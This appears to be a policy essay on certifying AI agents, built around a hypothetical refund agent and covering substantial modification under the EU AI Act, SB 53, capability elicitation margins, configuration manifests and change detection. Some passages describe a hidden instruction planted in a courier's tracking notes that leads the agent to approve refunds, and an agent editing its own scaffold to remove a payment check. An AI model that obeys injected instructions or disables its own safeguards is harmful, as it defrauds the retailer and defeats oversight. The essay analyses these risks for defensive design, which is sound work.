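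The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C had tested their systems with the old risk scores, so C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

Suppose C uses more sensitive alarms for patients whose predicted risk of death is above 10%. The old version of A gave one patient a risk of 12%, and the new version gives 8%, so C now uses its less sensitive alarms for that patient. C's vendor tested those alarms only on patients whom the old version rated below 10%, so their settings may be wrong for this patient even if 8% is the better estimate.

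The European Commission's draft guidelines partly answer this question by explaining when several AI systems count as one. The Commission treats them as a single system when they form part of a larger one and together materially influence a decision about an individual. It does the same for agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk task among several agents that each look harmless. Procedural or preparatory functions can still be exempt if they are genuinely separable and their outputs do not materially influence individual cases.

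The draft applies this principle only to deciding whether a system is high-risk, not to modifications. If the Commission extended it to modifications, an update to System A would count as a change to the whole chain, and someone would have to check B and C as well. That seems right for the patient, but it would also require a provider for the whole chain. The obvious candidate is the hospital, which connected the systems but may have no access to their data or test results. The draft is also non-binding, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page lists 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments before formal adoption.

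### Changed from what?

A provider can identify a modification only by comparing the current system with the one it assessed. For ordinary software, it can compare two versions. An agent's behaviour also depends on its state while running, which includes the contents of its memory, the tool definitions it has loaded and the permissions in force. Without a record of this state from the first assessment, nobody can later show what has changed.

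Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Drift here means a change in behaviour while an agent runs, for example because it has added to its memory. Without a defined starting state, no one can distinguish adaptation that the provider anticipated from a substantial modification.

This conclusion applies only to drift that nobody can trace. A developer can make drift traceable by saving copies of an agent's memory and logging its tool definitions and permissions. The exception for continuous learning may then cover changes to memory, provided that the developer set limits in advance and assessed the agent within them. But even with a perfect record, the developer would still have to work out which changes matter, because thousands of new notes might not affect any of the agent's decisions,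 while one misleading note might affect many.

Nannini and colleagues say that a provider's first task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory would reveal the refund agent's new bank-transfer tool, but it would not reveal that the agent had become more lenient while using the same tools and serving the same kinds of customer.

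General-purpose systems often have no first assessment, so, as CERRE points out, the framework for substantial modification does not work the same way for them. A company that turns a general assistant into an agent by adding tools and planning has no assessed purpose or performance to compare the result with.

Live testing makes it unclear when a system has legally changed. Providers often run A/B tests, in which they send a random share of users to a new version and compare the results. CERRE notes that the law could treat this either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a high-risk agent might need a new conformity assessment before the test meant to show whether the new version works well.

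### Prompting to avoid the threshold

A developer can change an agent's behavior by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, or by rewriting the agent's instructions and leaving the model's weights unchanged. Either method might make the refund agent stricter about damaged goods, but the law gives the developer a reason to prefer rewriting the instructions.

The separate rules for general-purpose models are part of the reason. CERRE explains that a company can become the provider of such a model if its modifications significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning can therefore make a company a provider, but a new prompt cannot, because it does not modify the model.

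The test for substantial modification should in principle treat revised prompts and fine-tuning alike, because it depends on a change's effects. CERRE lists both among the changes that can alter a system's risks, and in its recruiting example a prompt template makes the tool high-risk. But fine-tuning involves a training set, a computing bill and new weights, so it is hard to describe as routine maintenance. A developer who wants to avoid a new assessment can more easily persuade itself, and an inspector, that adding a paragraph to a prompt is a minor edit.

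The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so this is a prediction about incentives, not an observation of what companies do. Prompting is also often the better method regardless of the law, because it is cheap and easy to reverse. The risk is that a developer chooses prompting when fine-tuning would have been more reliable, or skips tests that it would have run on new weights. Gringras's experiments with reworded instructions suggest that skipping those tests would be a mistake.

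### The refund agent's six changes

The example now assumes that the refund agent is a high-risk system, that the rules already apply, and that the January tests were part of its first conformity assessment. The software firm is the provider. In its documents, the firm states that the agent settles claims under the retailer's policy and pays refunds to the card used for the order. The documents list the model version and include no planned changes. The table covers each change separately, as if it were the only change to the January version.

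| Change | Made by | Substantial? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Software firm | Disputed | Whether test results change enough to affect compliance |
| Bank-transfer tool | Retailer | Yes | It adds a function and a new way to lose money |
| Free-text notes in the tracking tool | Courier | Disputed | Whether a supplier's tool is part of the AI system |
| New model under the old name | Model provider | Probably | How the new model performs, and who is responsible |
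| Step budget raised to 200 | Retailer | Disputed | Whether the firm assessed the agent at that setting |
| Team with shared memory | Software firm | Yes, almost certainly | It changes the architecture |

**The bank-transfer tool** is the clearest case. The January documents limit payments to the original card, and the retailer has removed that limit. A fraudster can now supply an account number. That is a new hazard under the Blue Guide and a new kind of attack under the draft Cyber Resilience Act test. The retailer has also arguably changed the agent's purpose. It therefore becomes the provider and must arrange a new assessment, with the software firm's help. The retailer would not have these duties if the firm had offered bank transfers as an option and covered them in its own assessment.

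**The team of agents** is nearly as clear a case, because Recital 128 names a change of software architecture as an example. The firm could argue that compliance is not affected because the team performs as well as the single agent did, but given Srinivasan and colleagues' results for teams, it would have to test that claim. It also could not present the agent that checks evidence as a separate, preparatory system, because that agent's findings influence every payment. The new assessment would also have to set limits for the shared memory, or later changes to the memory might count as unplanned modifications.

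**The new model** is the change most like CERRE's example of a vendor that swaps the model. The firm named the old version in its documents and did not plan for a replacement, so the change is unforeseen. It probably affects accuracy and the agent's resistance to persuasion, but the €200 limit still holds if the payment system enforces it. Responsibility is harder to settle, because Article 25(1)(b), read literally, could make the model provider the provider of a refund agent it doesn't know exists. Holding the software firm responsible would be more sensible, because that firm can use the written agreement under Article 25(4) to insist on a fixed model version or require notice of changes.

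**The courier's notes** make the same problem harder. The tracking tool is not an AI system, so the Commission's principle about combined AI systems does not clearly cover it. But the model now reads text written by strangers, and someone could hide an instruction in it, such as an order to approve the refund. Under the draft Cyber Resilience Act test, this is a new route for attackers. The effect is serious enough for a new assessment, even if one could argue that the refund agent is unchanged and has only received different information. Still, it would be odd to make a courier the provider of an AI system because it added a field to its tracking tool.

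**The step budget** resembles the recruiting system's settings. If the software firm had offered a range of 20 to 200 steps and tested both ends, the retailer's change would count as planned and no reassessment would be needed. But the January tests covered only 20 steps. New tests are needed to determine whether the larger budget affects compliance, and the retailer is unlikely to think of running them because it changed only one number.

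**The reworded prompt** is the change most likely to count as maintenance. It adds no capability, which is CERRE's criterion for prompts, and the agent's purpose stays the same. However, the agent now decides when to ask for a photograph, so it may become easier to cheat, or may demand more evidence from some customers than from others with the same claim. The firm cannot know without testing the new prompt before release. If it repeats the January tests and the results hold, it has a good case that the change is not substantial.

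If the changes happen in order, the retailer replaces the software firm as the provider when it connects the bank-transfer tool. The courier and the model provider then change an agent for which the retailer is legally responsible, though the retailer may not hear about either change. When the software firm later splits the agent into a team, it makes a substantial modification to what is now the retailer's system, and on a literal reading of Article 25 it becomes the provider again.

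## Can a certificate attach to the weights or the scaffold alone?

An agent's certificate would be easier to keep up to date if it covered only one part of the agent. The weights are the obvious candidate, because the model provider can identify them with a checksum that changes if any weight does. Many products also share the same weights, so one assessment could serve them all. Retailers with refund agents built on the same model, for example, would not each have to test whether it can help someone make nerve gas.

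*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) adds a practical reason. The companies that train large models generally have the resources to reduce their risks. The businesses that adapt those models are far more numerous and varied, and may know too little about a model to judge how their changes affect it.

### Rules that already apply to modified models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for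 one that does not. The Commission expects a modification this large to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. Suppose the refund agent's model was trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software firm fine-tunes it on a million refund conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Those 1 billion tokens would add about 0.01% to the original compute. The firm would need more than 3.3 billion such conversations to cross the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

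By contrast, the Commission treats whatever the original provider does to a model after the main training run as development of the same model, so the provider could retrain the weights behind the refund agent several times and still supply the same model. It has to keep the documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. But a certificate that named only "the model" in this sense could cover weights that no assessor had tested.

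A checksum, by contrast, changes if the provider stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, proposes measuring the change in behaviour directly. Testers would compare what the old and new models can do, or compare their answers question by question. A cheaper method would predict the change from proxies, such as the amount of fine-tuning data. The study sets no thresholds and leaves open how far to take scaffolds and other parts of a system into account.

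California's SB 53 relies more on the developer's judgement. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer that releases a new model of this size, or a "substantially modified version" of one, must publish a transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These duties are already in effect, according to the National Law Review.

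SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish how it decides whether a modification is substantial, as part of a safety framework that it must then follow. A developer could count a major new scaffold for its own coding agent as a substantial modification, or write criteria that concern only training. A software firm that builds a scaffold around another company's model has no duty to report, because the law applies to those who train frontier models.

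An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with scaffolds explicitly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June 2024 version, which treated a fine-tuned model as a new one once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of the bill's threshold for an original model, close to the Commission's third. The bill would also have required the original developer to have reasonable safeguards against critical harm caused by "derivatives", including copies that someone had given tools or combined with other software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (MultiState, 2025).

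Neither rule now in force was designed for checking whether old test results still hold. The Commission's threshold determines who has a provider's duties, and a high threshold makes sense for that purpose because it spares thousands of small firms from those duties. An assessor who used it to decide whether a certificate was still valid would miss almost every change that matters.

### Gains that need little or no training

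A compute threshold measures the compute used to change the weights. A new prompt, tool or control loop takes no training, so it counts as zero however much it changes the agent. The bank-transfer tool, the larger step budget and the new team of refund agents would all fall below the threshold.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results for tools, prompts, scaffolds and other improvements made after a model's main training. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same result without the improvement. One small model, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute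 to train. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the small model's original training.

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some needed no training. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on one benchmark, and an agent scaffold called LATS gave one of more than 10 on a coding test. Neither would have changed the checksum of the weights.

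These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers may report the benchmarks where their methods look best. A factor can also be large because extra training hardly helps on a particular benchmark. The models are also old. Developers have since trained newer ones to use tools and reason step by step, so part of these gains is probably already in the weights.

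More recent experiments show that large gains are still possible. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested models with much larger token budgets than usual. It used one simple scaffold that summarised old messages when they grew too long and let the model submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
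|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

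The two large averages hide big differences between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. The gains on software tasks are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. Still, a tenfold increase like the refund agent's can have a large effect or almost none, and an assessor cannot tell which from the weights.

The hacking results matter most for a safety certificate. On 71 exercises in which a model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. The testers had therefore not found the most these models could do, even with this one scaffold.

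### A maximum over scaffolds

A certificate saying that a model cannot do something dangerous makes a claim about every scaffold in which someone might run it. Let d(m,h) be the share of dangerous tasks that model m completes in scaffold h, with the tools and budget counted as part of h. The model's real capability is then

D(m) = the maximum of d(m,h) over all scaffolds h in a set H

and the certificate claims that D(m) ≤ 0.05, for example. Testers can try only a finite number of scaffolds, h₁ to hₖ. The highest result they find is

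Dₖ(m) = max{d(m,h₁), …, d(m,hₖ)} ≤ D(m)

Testing another scaffold can raise this figure but cannot lower it. Suppose the testers try three scaffolds in January, and the model completes 1%, 2% and 3% of the tasks. In June a hobbyist publishes a fourth scaffold, with which the same weights complete 9%. The claim was already false in January, but nobody had the scaffold that would have shown it.

Testers also have to estimate each d(m,h) from a limited number of attempts, so a lucky run can put a measured score above the true one. More attempts reduce this error, but not the uncertainty about scaffolds that nobody has tried.

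The set H also needs limits, because some scaffolds would make the claim trivially false. A scaffold that contained a finished hacking program would complete the task with any model, or with none, like the script that almost matched the best agents in Zhang and colleagues' study. In a roughly similar way, SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. A certificate could limit H to scaffolds that a small group could build without already having the solution, for example within a year and for under €100,000. That claim is narrower than "the model cannot do this", but testers can at least try to imitate such a group.

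To show that a model *can* do something, testers need only one scaffold in which it succeeds reliably, and no later scaffold can undo that result. A finding of dangerous capability can therefore attach to the weights permanently, while a finding of safety depends on what the testers tried.

### Strong elicitation and a safety margin

The usual remedy is to try hard to bring out the model's abilities and then assume that someone else will do better. Testers build several good scaffolds, supply useful tools and allow a large budget. The assessor adds a margin b to their best result and issues the certificate only if

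Dₖ(m) + b ≤ T

where T is the level of capability that would be dangerous.

The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes. Suppose T is 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the testers get the model to complete 22%. Adding a margin of 12 points, about the average gain from larger budgets on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, gives 34%, and the model passes. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Adding a margin based on that 29-point gap gives 51%, and the model fails.

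Adding points works badly near zero. If the limit were 5%, a margin of 12 points would fail every model, even one that scored zero. An assessor could multiply the odds of success instead. The rise from 33% to 62.2% multiplies the odds by about 3.3, and the same factor turns a score of 3% into about 9%. To stay under 5% with this margin, a model could score at most about 1.5% in testing. To show this with 95% confidence, the assessor would need about 200 independent attempts with no successes.

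Another way to leave a margin is to lower the bar for a dangerous result. Davidson and colleagues report that in 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated a capability threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. These rules are easy to apply, but the percentages still need a justification.

The best justification for a margin would come from older models. An assessor could take the scores that testers reported when a model came out, run the same weights in the best scaffolds available a year later, and measure the difference. Repeating this for many models would show what margin would have been wide enough for, say, 95% of them. It would also suggest an expiry date, because a margin based on one year of improvements is little guide to the third year. But newer models may gain more than older ones did. McFadyen and colleagues found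 that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, and warned that tests at a fixed budget may increasingly understate what models can do.

The slope of the results gives a second estimate. Suppose the model in the example completes 19.6% of the hacking tasks with 25 million tokens and 22% with 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues divide such a gain by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, to get the improvement for each tenfold increase in budget, which here is 8 points. If the trend continued, an attacker with ten times the budget would reach about 30%. The trend might not continue, but a margin smaller than 8 points would be hard to defend. The slope also covers only the budget, not better tools or scaffolds.

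Feedback also affects how much a model gains from repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. A hacker gets this feedback automatically, because the attack either works or fails, while someone following a model's advice on chemistry gets it slowly, if at all. Testers should therefore give the model the feedback that a real attacker would have.

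Elicitation takes skilled work, and testers put in different amounts of it. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and put less effort into the rest. METR treats its results as reasonable lower bounds. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, but sets no minimum effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that omits the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration. A certificate for weights should therefore list the scaffolds, tools, budgets and staff time behind it, so that readers can compare claims that a model cannot do something.

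A wide margin will block some harmless models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a smaller one may be enough if the developer monitors how people use the model and can restrict dangerous uses. The developer can do this while the model runs on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor what people build with them or withdraw them, so the margin has to cover everything that might follow, including fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the checksum, so the certificate no longer covers the modified weights, but that will not deter someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

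### What the scaffold can guarantee

The refund agent's payment system enforces the €200 limit with the January model, with its replacement, and even with a model deliberately trained to steal. This claim also covers an unlimited set, every model that might ever run in the scaffold. But an assessor can check it, because every model reaches the payment system in the same way, by sending a request. The assessor reads the code that handles requests and confirms that none can pay out more than €200 without approval, so no model needs to be tested.

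Several parts of the refund agent's certificate can work like this. Code can ensure that money goes only to the card that paid for the order, that the agent stops after twenty steps, and that the system records every payment. Not giving the agent a bank-transfer tool provides the same kind of assurance.

Such guarantees cover only what their wording specifies. A limit of €200 per refund doesn't stop the agent from paying €150 twice for the same order, so the limit has to apply to the whole order. The January model may never have done this, in which case ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong. A more capable replacement, or one more easily led by customers, might do it in its first week. A property that the assessor has checked in the code still holds when the model changes, but one only observed during tests may have depended on how the old model behaved.

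The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot get around the code. A missing tool gives little protection if the agent has a web browser and the retailer's banking password, or a code runner with access to the payment system. An agent that can edit its own scaffold, like the coding agent that Gertler and colleagues describe, can remove the check. The limit is therefore safest in a separate system that the agent has no permission to change. If that system requires an employee's approval, it still depends on people, because the employee can click "approve" without reading the case.

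Within these conditions, a scaffold can cap losses. If the payment system allows €5,000 a day in refunds without approval, even the worst model cannot pay out more than that in a day without approval. An insurer or a cautious retailer might find this more useful than a benchmark score. But spending limits don't prevent harm from refunds the agent fails to pay. A model that refused every claim would stay within the limits while denying thousands of customers refunds they were owed.

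### Replacing the model in a certified scaffold

Whether a customer gets the right answer depends on the model, so the part of the certificate that covers correct answers no longer holds if the model is replaced. The models Zhang and colleagues tested looked identical only when the scaffold made the important decisions.

A scaffold that suits one model can also be a poor choice for another. In Starace's experiment, the plan-first scaffold performed badly with Claude Haiku on the easier questions, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it produced the best result of any combination on the harder ones. The three-role scaffold beat the ReAct loop on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. The difference in tools weakens that comparison. A developer that certified the plan-first scaffold with Gemini could not assume that it would work with Haiku.

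Refusals and resistance to persuasion depend on the model too, because models differ in how reliably they follow instructions. A filter that blocks certain words will still work after the model is replaced, because it is ordinary code. If the filter is a language model that judges whether a request looks fraudulent, the assessor has a second set of weights to consider.

The following table separates the claims in the January certificate that can apply to the weights or the scaffold alone from those that apply only to the two together. It also adds two claims about hacking.

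| Claim | Weights alone | Scaffold alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model can complete a particular hacking task | Yes, once it has done so reliably in one scaffold | No |
| The model can complete no more than 5% of a set of hacking tasks | Only for a stated range of scaffolds, with a margin and an expiry date | No |
| Refunds go only to the original card | No | Yes, if code enforces it |
| Refunds above €200 need an employee's approval | No | Yes, if code enforces it |
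| The agent settles at least 95% of test cases correctly | No | No |
| The agent follows the returns policy when customers try to talk it out of doing so | No | No |

Developers can move some claims from the bottom of the table into the scaffold. If the policy requires a photograph for every damaged item worth more than €50, the program can refuse to pay until the customer uploads one, and that rule will still apply if the model changes. The model will still have to decide whether the photograph shows real damage. Turning more of these decisions into fixed rules will make the certificate last longer, but the retailer chose an agent because fixed rules handle unusual cases badly.

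## Can a certificate attach to the whole deployed configuration?

Neither the weights nor the scaffold alone could support the two claims that probably matter most to the retailer, that the agent makes correct decisions and that it resists persuasion. A certificate for the whole configuration can support both, because testers test the whole configuration. If an assessor runs the January cases and reports 96%, that figure already reflects how the model and scaffold interact. The certificate also needs no margin for untried scaffolds, since it covers only the tested one.

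The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, made this case to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026, argues that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. AIUC wants assessors to also examine prompts, tools, credentials, memory, transaction limits, human approval and the production environment. It discloses a commercial interest in such assessments, but the experiments on scaffolds support the same conclusion.

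### A manifest for the refund agent

To certify a configuration, the assessor first has to specify it, which a manifest can do by listing every part, with a cryptographic hash for each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and with a modern method nobody can in practice construct another file with the same hash.

| Entry | January value | Can the software firm fix it with a hash? |
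|---|---|---|
| Model | A version name on the provider's servers, plus the settings the firm sends | The settings, but not the weights |
| System prompt | Role, tone and returns policy | Yes |
| Control loop | The code of one release and the libraries it uses | Yes |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and input formats of three tools | Yes |
| Tool behaviour | What each tool does when the agent calls it | Only where the firm holds the tool's code |
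| Permissions | €200 limit without approval; payment to the original card only | The settings file, but not what the payment system does with it |
| Memory | Notes on open cases, deleted when a case closes | The deletion rule; the notes only as a snapshot |
| Computing budget | Twenty steps per case | Yes |
| Human approval | Three employees who review larger refunds | No |

The model is the most important entry, and the firm cannot verify it. The provider could publish a signed hash of the weights, but the firm would still have to trust that the provider used those weights to answer the firm's requests. Closed models also leave gaps in the evidence. In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose examining a model's training as well as its behaviour. If the provider keeps the training secret, the assessor has to leave that part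 out or rely on whatever documents exist.

A hash of the agent's notes would change with every case, so an alarm based on it would go off constantly. It is more useful to keep the rule for deleting notes fixed and save a copy of the memory at regular intervals.

The firm can also hash the manifest to get one number for the whole configuration, much as an RXSWIN identifies the approved software in a car. But any edit changes this number, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or adds a payment tool.

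The manifest also has to leave some dependencies out. The tracking tool depends on the courier's database, which depends on drivers scanning parcels, and as with the hospital's four linked AI systems, a change upstream can make the agent worse without altering any entry. A workable rule might be to list everything that determines what the model reads or what its actions do, and to state the remaining assumptions in words, such as "The tracking tool returns one of four status codes." That assumption became false when the courier added free-text notes. If the manifest had stated it, the retailer could at least have identified which assumption had failed.

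### How many certificates would this take?

Suppose the software firm offers three models, two scaffolds (a single agent or a team) and eight optional tools. Each tool can be on or off, so the number of possible configurations is

3 × 2 × 2⁸ = 1,536

A ninth optional tool would double it. Three refund limits and two step budgets would multiply it by six, to 9,216.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, and the estimate predates agents of this kind, so it is only a rough guide. At the estimated verification cost, checking all 1,536 configurations once would cost €4.6 million to €11.5 million.

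The firm would never need most of them, because it only has to certify the configurations its customers use. But each retailer's returns policy is part of the system prompt, so two retailers that choose identical options still have different configurations. With 400 retailers, the firm would need 400 certificates, costing €1.2 million to €3 million in total.

Updates are a worse problem than variety. A firm that released a new version every week and certified each one would pay €156,000 to €390,000 a year for a single retailer. According to Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, an AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, so the firm would have released four to eight newer versions by the time a certificate arrived.

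Slowing the releases down helps less than one might expect, because several companies can change the configuration. If it has n parts and each has a probability p of changing in a given week, independently of the others, the chance that nothing changes in t weeks is

(1 − p)^(n × t)

If a configuration has ten parts and each has a 5% chance of changing in a given week, the configuration has a 60% chance of staying the same for one week, a 13% chance for four weeks, and about a 0.1% chance for a quarter. A certificate that ended at the first change would hardly ever be valid. To be useful, a certificate for a configuration has to remain valid after some changes.

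### How Common Criteria deals with new versions

Product updates have long been a problem for Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. Its certificates cover an exact version, so when a developer fixes a security hole, the fixed version has no certificate. A buyer who must use certified products may then have to choose between the certified version and the patched one.

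The countries that recognise one another's certificates handle changes after certification through "assurance continuity", which CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) divides into maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment. The developer first analyses the impact of its changes, including which parts of the original evidence they affect. The *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024) from India's certification scheme, IC3S, presents this analysis as an alternative to "detailed and costly re-evaluation".

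A minor change requires only maintenance. The developer must show that changes to the product, its surroundings or its development environment do no harm, and an addendum to the certificate then lists the new version (JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* gives worked cases). A major change requires re-evaluation, but evaluators can reuse earlier work. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, describes both maintenance and re-evaluation as ways to extend a certificate without a completely new certification.

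Japan's scheme, described in JISEC's *Assurance Continuity*, uses re-assessment to check an unchanged certified product against attacks that have developed since its evaluation. Agents need something similar because if fraudsters discover a new way of phrasing a claim, the refund agent may start breaking its policy even though every hash in the manifest still matches.

An extra field in the refund agent's payment log would probably count as maintenance, because the firm could show that the model never reads the log. A new model would need re-evaluation. The reworded prompt would be as hard to classify as it was under the AI Act, because only tests can show whether it does harm.

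Common Criteria is stricter than the car rules in one way. Under R156, a maker can release a harmless update after recording its reasons, but under Common Criteria the certification body must accept each new version of a security product before that version is certified. A firm with weekly releases would need 52 acceptances a year. The requirement may be tolerable for smart cards, which have few releases, but an agent's assessor would probably have to automate most of the paperwork.

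### When do two deployments count as the same?

If a certificate for one shop's agent could also cover another shop's, the firm would need far fewer than 400. The AI Act does not say when two high-risk systems count as the same, as Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, points out. Ferrario proposes a test with three conditions. Two systems are the same at a given time if they

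- have the same function, meaning what their designers made them to do
- have the same trustworthiness profile, meaning the list of requirements for working properly and the ways of measuring them
- are at the same trustworthiness level, a grade calculated from those measurements.

The same conditions determine whether a system still counts as the same system after an update. Grades come in steps, so a small drop in accuracy matters only if it crosses a grade boundary.

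Suppose a shoe shop and an electronics shop install the same release of the refund agent. Both use it to settle claims under their own policies, so the function matches. Both require correct decisions, payment to the original card and resistance to persuasion, and they measure these in the same way, so the profile matches. The top grade requires at least 95% correct decisions and the middle grade at least 90%. The shoe shop's agent gets 97% right, but the electronics shop's agent gets only 93% because it handles warranty claims, which are harder. Their grades differ, so under Ferrario's test they are different systems, even though their code and weights are identical.

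A rival firm's agent with a different model and scaffold would count as the same system as the shoe shop's if it had the same function and profile and also scored 97%. That seems reasonable for a buyer comparing offers. In Ferrario's example, an airport authority is asked to pay more for one of two border-control systems that differ mainly in speed. Whether the two count as the same system depends on whether speed belongs in the profile.

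It is less helpful for deciding whether a certificate carries over. To find out whether the electronics shop's agent has the same grade, somebody has to test it there, and the firm hoped to avoid those tests. The firm can still use the criteria to learn early that a certificate will not carry over, for instance if the second shop also requires a decision within a minute and nobody has measured speed.

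Ferrario also wants authorities to use the test when an incident in one system might call for corrections in another. For this purpose, the manifest seems a better guide than the test. If the shoe shop's agent follows a hidden instruction in a courier's note, the electronics shop's agent is probably vulnerable too, despite its lower grade, because it has the same weights and tool, while the rival's agent may not be.

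Ferrario would allow a temporary decline in one area if others remain high, but faster replies shouldn't compensate for payments to the wrong card. Whoever writes the profile can prevent this by giving the lowest grade to any agent that breaks a hard limit. Under a strict reading of the criteria, an agent also becomes a new system when it improves enough to reach a higher grade, which would discourage improvements if it meant a new assessment.

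### Noticing that something has changed

These rules help only if someone knows the configuration has changed. Ordinary change control assumes that someone starts each change and leaves a record. *Change Control for AI* (2026), from Kovrr, which sells risk-management software, lists three ways AI systems break this assumption: retraining alters behaviour without altering code, a provider can revise a hosted model without notice, and a new document in a store that the system searches can change its answers without a release.

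The parts the software firm holds are easy to check. The firm signs the manifest with a private key, so anyone can confirm who issued it and that nobody has edited it since. The program recalculates the hashes whenever it starts and does not run if one differs. It should compare tool definitions again each time it connects to a supplier. The check has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it, for the same reason as the payment limit.

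A tool's behavior can change even if its definition doesn't, so the firm also has to test the tool itself. It could look up the same test parcel every night and compare the answer with January's. It would need a test account for the payment tool, since it can hardly repeat real refunds.

If a model changes but keeps the same name, the firm can only examine its behaviour. It can send the model a fixed set of claims at regular intervals and compare the decisions with the baseline, allowing for the variation in answers that occurs even when the model hasn't changed. The number of claims needed depends on how small a change the firm wants to detect.

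Bena and colleagues' experiment suggests a check that needs no list of correct answers. Their application chose the most relevant items from a list of security checks, then chose again after the researchers had shuffled the list. They measured order bias as

1 − (items chosen both times ÷ items chosen each time)

so an application that ignored the order would score 0. With only the model changed, the average was 0.52 for Gemma, 0.64 for Mistral, 0.66 for Llama and 0.76 for DeepSeek. If a certificate allowed at most 0.65, the application would pass with Mistral and fail with Llama.

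For the refund agent, the firm could present the same evidence in two orders and count how often the decision changes. Judging by Bena and colleagues' figures, this might expose a switch from Gemma to DeepSeek, but probably not one from Mistral to Llama. Some of each score may also be due to randomness, because a model can make different decisions when given the same evidence in the same order.

The refund agent's six changes would first show up in different places.

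| Change | Where the firm could first see it |
|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Hash of the system prompt |
| Bank-transfer tool | Hash of the tool definitions |
| Free-text notes in the tracking tool | Nightly look-up of a test parcel, if that parcel has a note |
| New model under the old name | Repeated test claims |
| Step budget raised to 200 | Hash of the settings |
| Team with shared memory | Hash of the control loop; later changes only in memory snapshots |

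Hashes detect the changes made by the firm and the retailer, who presumably already know about them. The firm can detect the two changes made by outside suppliers only through its tests, which can miss them.

Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened. AIUC recommends recording the agent's inputs, retrieved content, tool calls and their results, the permissions it used and any human decisions. It advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. With such a log, an investigator could find the first free-text note from the courier and every refund that followed such a note. AIUC-1's *Accountability* requirements include tamper-evident storage for these records. One common method puts a hash of the previous entry into each new one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes.

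### What users and overseers cannot see

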